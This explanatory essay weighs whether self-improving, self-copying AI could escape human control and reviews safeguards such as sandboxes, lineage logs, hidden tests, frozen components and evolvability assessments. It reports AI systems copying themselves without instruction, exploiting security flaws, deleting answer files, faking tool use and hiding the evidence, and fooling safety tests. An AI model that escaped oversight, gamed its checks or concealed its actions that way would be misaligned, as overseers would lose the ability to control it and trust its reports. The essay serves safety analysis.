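According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. This ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible, even though it did not come from evolution.

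### How much caution does the uncertainty justify?

Müller and colleagues think people should act before these questions are settled. They appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues want people to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

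Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that caution can do. He says opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But he is open to a narrower principle for irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the argument over principles suggests.

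Boudry accepts that judging complex AIs only by their behaviour carries some risk, but says that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison leaves out that a hidden flaw in an AI model is present in every copy of it, so a failure can spread further than a bite from one flawed dog.

The *Evolvable AI* paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, referring to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry thought the comparison was overblown, because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always bred AIs. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was about regulation. They said the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known beforehand, and stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and says it will be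 just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. That difficulty is also a reason to be less confident that none will appear soon.

### Could evolution make long-run control impossible?

*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that control would eventually fail however careful people were. The essay is about fully autonomous AI, which could maintain itself without people, including by making its own replacement parts. Its argument has five main steps:

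1. The AI's hardware wears out, so it has to keep making new parts. It also keeps learning new code.
2. The parts and the code vary, and some variants have effects that help them last or spread. Selection therefore acts inside a single AI, even if it has no rivals.
3. To protect people, a control system has to detect what the variants do in the world, predict the consequences and correct the harmful ones. It can keep track of only a tiny fraction of these effects.
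4. Harmful effects that the control system misses will accumulate if they help the variants spread.
5. Machines and people need different conditions. Hardware can survive a wider range of temperatures than people can, and making it takes extreme heat. The changes that accumulate would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

Remmelt (2025) argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that a control algorithm works only through computation, while evolution works through every physical interaction between the AI's components and their surroundings. Greater intelligence may not solve this. Remmelt notes that even a single-celled parasite, *Toxoplasma*, makes rats attracted to the smell of cat urine, so that a cat eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. Adding another AI to supervise the first would not help either, because something would have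 to control the supervisor.

One reader of the essay objects that computers already copy software with practically perfect accuracy. According to the essay, correcting a flipped bit is easy because a reference copy exists, but an AI that keeps learning has no fixed correct version to compare itself with. Another reader suggests keeping only the AI's goals fixed, protected by many redundant copies, while it learns new facts, and the essay doesn't show that this is impossible.

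Another reader doubts that the process would have a measurable effect before the sun explodes. The essay estimates at most hundreds of years until human extinction, but its main numerical support is a projection of energy use. If energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This is a good reason to think the growth can't last that long, but it isn't evidence of how fast harmful variants would spread.

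That speed depends heavily on how often the variants reproduce. If a variant starts as one copy in a million and multiplies 1% faster than the rest, it takes about

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390 \text{ generations}$$

to make up half the population. For hardware replaced every five years, that is almost 7,000 years. For software copied every hour, it is 58 days. But a control system that removed just 2% of the variant's copies in each generation would make it shrink, because $1.01 \times 0.98 \approx 0.99$. The essay makes it plausible that no control system could track everything, but it doesn't establish that a control system couldn't recognise enough of the harmful variants to stop them.

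Its best argument is that selection would tend to remove a restriction that protects only people, because the restriction would slow an autonomous AI's reproduction. Animals, by contrast, keep their immune systems because these help them reproduce. The restriction would survive if people copied only the AIs that kept it, just as breeders keep dogs tame by selecting for tameness. The essay's conclusion is therefore most convincing for AIs that already reproduce without people, a situation that Boudry also considers dangerous.

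### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Some of the disagreement is about what words mean, such as whether market competition counts as natural selection or whether a language model can really deceive. Experiments can't settle those questions or determine how much caution is worthwhile. But several of the main disagreements are about facts.

People could measure how close current systems are to an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties: it can copy itself, changes persist in later versions, it has ways of producing variation, something selects among the variants, and it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inherited changes, variation and selection, but its agents reproduce only when a separate program picks them. A version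 whose agents could rent servers and start their own copies would be much closer to what Müller and colleagues fear, even if it scored no better on programming tests.

Researchers could test whether greater ability weakens control by giving models of increasing ability the same safety training and restrictions. Müller and colleagues should expect the more capable models to get around the restrictions more often, while Boudry should expect little change unless someone gives the models a reason to try. But a low escape rate would be hard to interpret if the more capable models were also better at recognising tests.

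Hendrycks and Boudry make opposite predictions about which traits competition favours. Boudry cites a claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, but this is weak evidence if developers also use such tests to decide which models to release. Tracking which open-weight models people copy and modify, and whether versions with weaker safeguards spread faster, would give better evidence. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record how each version descends from earlier ones, which would make this easier to study.

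Whether feral AIs could persist depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody deletes it. An outbreak dies out if the average stays below one, but otherwise the outcome depends on whether defenders can adapt faster than the AIs. Researchers could measure this on a closed network, using agents that rewrite their own code and automated defenders that try to remove them. The experiment would be riskier than Tierra because the agents could run on ordinary computers if they got out.

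## Which safeguards exist, and what do they cost?

Breeding AIs is safer than letting them spread by themselves only while people control the copying and the scoring. Researchers who evolve coding agents use several precautions to keep that control. These have worked reasonably well in small experiments, where people had time to inspect what the search produced. Most add little burden, but the others take up human attention or put useful parts of the system off limits. Proposed rules for evolving AI in general are much less developed, and most would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

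### Isolated execution and time limits

An agent that edits its own program runs code that nobody has read. One bad command could delete the researchers' files, and a more capable agent might copy itself to another machine. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The agents could install common software packages but had no access to the wider internet. For *Hyperagents*, in which the agent can also edit its own improvement procedure, Zhang and colleagues added limits on memory and computation.

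Neither experiment shows much about how strong a sandbox needs to be. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, so probably none of them tried to get out. More capable agents would be a harder test, since Müller and colleagues cite work in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves. The sandbox also has a gap by design, because an agent that runs on a company's language model has to send requests to that company. The sandbox has to protect the scoring program as well as the outside world. In an older experiment, one evolved program deleted the files with the correct answers and got a perfect score.

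Sandboxing costs little money but narrows the search, because an isolated agent can't learn from live websites or real customers. Zhang and colleagues also kept the evolved agents out of real software projects, which delayed any practical benefit.

An edited agent can get stuck in an endless loop, and a time limit keeps it from using up the budget. The prompt used to request improvements to the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents included a warning about such loops. A time limit does little to prevent damage, because an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. A limit can also exclude good but slow designs, and the better agents in this search cost more to run than the starting agent.

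### Recorded lineages, rollback and human review

If an evolved agent misbehaves, researchers need to find the change that caused it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive stores every change and test result, so they can trace a fault through the agent's lineage and return to a version from before the fault appeared. They caught the agent that had removed the tool-use markers this way. The *Hyperagents* logs of prompts, tool calls, failures and edits are also public, so outsiders can check them.

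Storing these records is cheap, but reading them isn't. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 changes in about two weeks, or one every four hours. If a programmer needs ten minutes per change, reading them all takes

$$80 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 13 \text{ hours}$$

which is affordable next to the $22,000 that the run cost. Klarna's search with AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. At the same speed, reading those would take 1,000 hours, so two people would have to read day and night for the whole three weeks. Reading only the winner's lineage is far cheaper, and in the marker case it meant reading two changes. But it leaves the rest of the archive unchecked, and the next winner may come from there.

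Human review also helps only if it happens early enough. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people monitored the changes but did not approve each one before it ran. That was acceptable in a sandbox, where researchers can undo everything by deleting a container. Outside a sandbox, rollback can restore an agent's old code, but it can't recall an email or recover a copy that has left the machine. Requiring approval before every run would address this, but the search would have to wait for a person each time. The *Hyperagents* paper warns that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, which may make today's safeguards infeasible.

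Records are trustworthy only if the agent can't alter how they are made. A hyperagent may rewrite its own memory and logging, so its logs could mislead the people who rely on them, as happened with the marker detector. A separate program outside the agent's reach should keep the log.

### Hidden scoring code and held-out tests

Hiding the scoring code makes it harder for an agent to write changes that exploit it. This helped in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the code. However, the agent that removed the markers did so without seeing the code. A search can still find a loophole by accident, and selection then preserves it.

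Hiding the tests also removes information that could guide the search, since a score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. The researchers compromised by showing the hidden tests to the model that diagnosed failures, so they had to check the agents' code for leaked answers.

Held-out tests check whether a candidate that does well on the tasks that guided the search also does well elsewhere. In *Hyperagents*, the paper-review task used 300 papers. The agents got feedback on 100, the search used another 100 to choose parents, and the last 100 were kept for the final test. This left two-thirds of the papers unavailable as feedback. The final test of a winner added little computation, since testing one agent on 100 papers took about 0.5 million tokens, or about 0.6% of the estimated 83.6 million for the whole run.

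The robot task had a tougher final test. During the search, agents wrote reward functions that taught a simulated robot to walk forward, but in the test they had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. A reward based directly on height produces a robot that stands still and tall, but the evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump. Since rewards for walking don't produce jumping, the agents must have learned something more general than how to pass the original task.

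Held-out tests can't reveal a flaw that they share with the training tasks. All 300 papers came with human reviewers' decisions, so an agent that copied the reviewers' biases would do well on every set. Zhang and colleagues also point out that keeping test tasks secret does not stop agents from gaming the tasks they can see. A test is no longer held out once people use its results to choose between candidates, so a long project needs a steady supply of new tests.

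### Parts that evolution may not edit

The most direct way to protect a test or a safeguard is to put it where the agent can't change it. The table compares what the two systems allowed.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that turns failures into instructions for the next edit | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one extra experiment |
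| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine kept its improvement procedure fixed. The procedure suited programming, but on paper review the system usually made no progress until people adapted the procedure by hand. Keeping it fixed therefore either limits the range of tasks on which the system can improve or requires human labour.

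Keeping the parent-selection rule fixed caused no measurable loss in performance. In the extra experiment, the search began by picking parents at random, and the hyperagents could rewrite the selection rule. In every run, they replaced it with one that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing rarely tried ones, a well-known idea in computer science. The table shows the median score over five runs, averaged across paper review and robot rewards.

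| How the search picks parents | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 |
| By a rule that the agents can rewrite | 0.491 |
| By a fixed rule that people designed | 0.532 |

The differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the human-designed rule for choosing parents is better, but it also gives no reason to let the system evolve that rule. The evolved rules became complicated and sensitive to their settings, and no single strategy was best across runs. Keeping the choice of parents fixed was also the safer option in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but Zhang and colleagues did it to save computation, because evolving the choice might take exponentially more.

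A restriction also needs software to enforce it. In the search for memory-saving programs, comments in the code marked some lines as off limits, but a mutation changed those lines anyway. Even an enforced restriction can reduce task success if it is too broad. In the experiments by So and colleagues, a general rule about safeguards lowered task success far more than freezing the most important safeguard did.

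Zhang and colleagues don't regard the present limits as permanent. They describe a future in which a system can modify its selection rule and evaluation, then its execution environment, and eventually its hardware. They note, correctly, that every real system has some fixed boundary, but the order in which these parts become modifiable matters a lot for control. A system that can edit its evaluation can change what counts as an improvement, and one that can edit its execution environment can remove its own sandbox. Experiments so far show a clear benefit from letting a system modify its improvement procedure, but none from letting it modify anything beyond that.

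### Making safety part of the score

Selection erodes traits that the score doesn't measure, so an obvious remedy is to score safety too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could develop better safeguards, or become more transparent, if its evaluation rewarded these properties. Their attempt to evolve agents that don't fake tool use was a small trial of this idea, and the lineage with the perfect score had disabled the detector for faked tool use.

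A simple example shows why this is likely to happen again. Suppose fitness is the percentage of tasks solved plus a safety score out of 100:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Measured safety | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Openly unsafe | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Unsafe, but fools the safety test | 62 | 100 | 162 |

If agents were scored only on tasks, the openly unsafe agent would win. Adding safety to the score helps by eliminating that agent, but it also increases the lead of the agent that fools the safety test over the mostly safe one from 2 points to 12. Giving measured safety more weight increases the advantage an agent gets from fooling the test.

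A pass mark reduces this incentive. If every agent with a safety score of at least 80 qualifies and only tasks count after that, an agent that would have passed honestly gains nothing by fooling the test. The deceptive agent in the table still wins, but only by the 2 points it gained on tasks. The drawback is that selection no longer favours agents that are safer than the minimum.

People can also keep one safety test out of selection and use it as an alarm. This works only if they respond to a failure by stopping the search and finding the cause. If they delete the agent that failed and carry on, the test becomes part of selection and no longer works as an alarm.

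Zhang and colleagues mention another option, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. This part could still halt the agent however much the agent changed, but it would first have to detect a problem. If the evaluator is fixed, a changing population has plenty of time to evolve behaviour that it misses. Updating the evaluator would help, but people would have to keep doing so for as long as the search runs.

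### Reproduction centres for evolving robots

Controlling reproduction is easiest when each new individual needs a physical body. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider robots that breed in the real world. A computer mixes or mutates the digital blueprints of successful robots, and a factory with 3D printers and robot arms builds the offspring. People design the evolutionary process rather than the robots.

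The robots would not need human-level intelligence to do harm. They could multiply like locusts until they exhausted local resources, or become good at a task in a harmful way, for instance by cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Eiben and colleagues propose several controls and also ask how evolution might get round them:

| Control | How evolution might get round it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
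| Robots can reproduce only in a few central facilities, which limit numbers, test new robots and have a kill switch | Robots find a way to reproduce elsewhere, which the researchers consider very unlikely | Make every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control |
| Simulations use data from the robots to predict where evolution is heading | Robots stop sharing their data | Put a mandatory data recorder in every robot, like those in aircraft |
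| Designers give robots safe goals, such as having no wish to reproduce independently | The goals change over the generations | Check the goals of every new robot before it leaves the facility |

The people who operate a kill switch may be its weakest point. They might give more energy to robots with big eyes or endearing sounds, or find it harder to switch them off, and selection would then favour those features. People might also come to see the robots as a form of life and object to ending their evolution. Eiben and colleagues expect an arms race in which the controls have to keep changing. They also say nobody yet understands the evolutionary process well enough to take proper responsibility for it.

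The central facility is still a strong safeguard, because a robot can't print a battery in the wild. The facility can also reject a dangerous blueprint before building it. But evolution can then go no faster than the facility can build robots, and the robots can't reproduce on the spot in a mine or on another planet, which is one of the main reasons for wanting them to evolve.

### Complete central control of AI reproduction

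Software has no such bottleneck, yet Müller and colleagues want an even stricter rule for it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They reason that imperfect control selects for AIs that can escape it.

That standard is probably unattainable and stricter than necessary, since containment can work with some gaps. But nobody knows in advance how large those gaps can be, and a mistake may be irreversible, so aiming for much stricter control than the average case requires is reasonable.

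How much limits on AI reproduction would restrict depends on what counts as reproduction. Companies routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and researchers copy models to test them. If every copy needed permission from a central authority, ordinary computing would slow down, and the authority would have great power over who may use AI. A narrower rule could allow copies that people order and forbid only those that an AI makes on its own initiative. It would restrict very little current work, but someone would have to decide whether it applies to an agent that starts ten helpers to finish a job its user gave it.

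### The evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh think that regulators can't enforce any such control without a test for when an AI system has become evolvable. In a July 2026 letter, they propose adding one to existing risk assessments, which mostly cover what a model can do and what people intend to use it for. The test would check the whole system around the model for five properties. The last column of the table shows how it applies to a hypothetical commercial assistant with a memory and a web browser.

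| Property | Forms it can take | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The system creates new instances of itself | No |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small sets of added weights) persist | Yes, in its memory |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training, merging models, making new tools | Yes, when the developer trains it further |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, evading detection | Yes, through engagement and sales |
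| Access | Browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots | Yes, through its browser |

So a fairly harmless product has four of the five properties. The letter doesn't specify how many a system must have, or to what degree, before controls apply. A rule based on counting them would probably flag most of the industry's products. A better test is whether the properties form a loop that can run without people. They don't form one in the assistant, because the developer makes each new version.

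The conditions Rana and Singh propose for release are more definite. They would not allow an agent to acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would have to run in a sandbox and carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Developers would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance, to check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations.

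Another condition is independent logging of risky tool calls, which addresses a weakness already seen in experiments. If a separate program had recorded the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool use, removing the markers from the agent's own log would not have hidden the fake calls.

Rana and Singh also want lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Keeping these records is modest work for a company that releases a new version every month, but it is more demanding for agents that change while they work. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent has no obvious moment of release at which to apply a threshold, so its developer would have to repeat the assessment during use or limit in advance what it can change.

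### Would any of this work for open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control how many copies exist. Central control of reproduction would therefore require either withholding the weights of capable models or controlling the computers that run them. Withholding weights takes away benefits that many researchers depend on, including the ability to study a model's internals. Controlling computers may work for large cloud services, but much less well for small models on privately owned machines.

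The assessment faces a different problem, because evolvability depends on the harness, the program around the model. Weights alone don't copy, vary or select anything, so a developer could honestly report that an open-weight model has none of the five properties on the day of its release, even though somebody else can add them later. Regulators could apply the rules to whoever builds the complete agent, but that may be an anonymous individual. They could instead ask the developer to test the model inside the most evolvable harness available, which would be more informative but would not cover harnesses invented later.

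Building the loop takes little effort. The code that Zhang and colleagues published for the Darwin Gödel Machine starts a search with one command. It comes with a warning that it runs untrusted, model-generated code that may behave destructively, and it leaves the risk to the user. Money is not much of a barrier either. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5 in the original experiment, so testing 80 agents would cost at most

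$$80 \times \$5 = \$400$$

plus the cost of writing the edits. The Mendel Gödel Machine has since made large gains using only an open-weight model. Someone who repeats this at home can simply switch off the sandbox, and no company can respond by closing the account, as it could if the agent ran on a company's own servers.

Signatures and lineage records would still help. Cloud services could refuse to run unsigned agents, and websites that host models could require a record of which models went into a merge. These measures would benefit careful users and somewhat inconvenience careless ones. But revoking a signature doesn't delete copies already downloaded, and a criminal has no reason to keep records. Developers therefore have full control over an open-weight model only until they publish it.

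### Developers' thresholds for AI-accelerated research

AI companies also set limits for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

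By the time a company can measure a large acceleration, it already has the models that caused it, so acting on expectations lets it respond earlier. But doing so raises the risk of false alarms and relies more on the company's own forecasts, which outsiders can't check without the evidence behind them.

Such a threshold covers cases that an evolvability assessment would miss. For example, engineers who use AI to write code can double a company's pace without any system that copies or selects itself. The threshold would in turn miss a hobbyist's self-editing agent, which may have most of the five properties but no effect on the pace of AI research.

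The strongest response to a crossed threshold would be to slow down. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reports that in June Anthropic supported making it possible to slow or temporarily stop development of the most advanced AI. It did not promise to use that option. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, so a pause would be very expensive for it, especially if its competitors kept developing.
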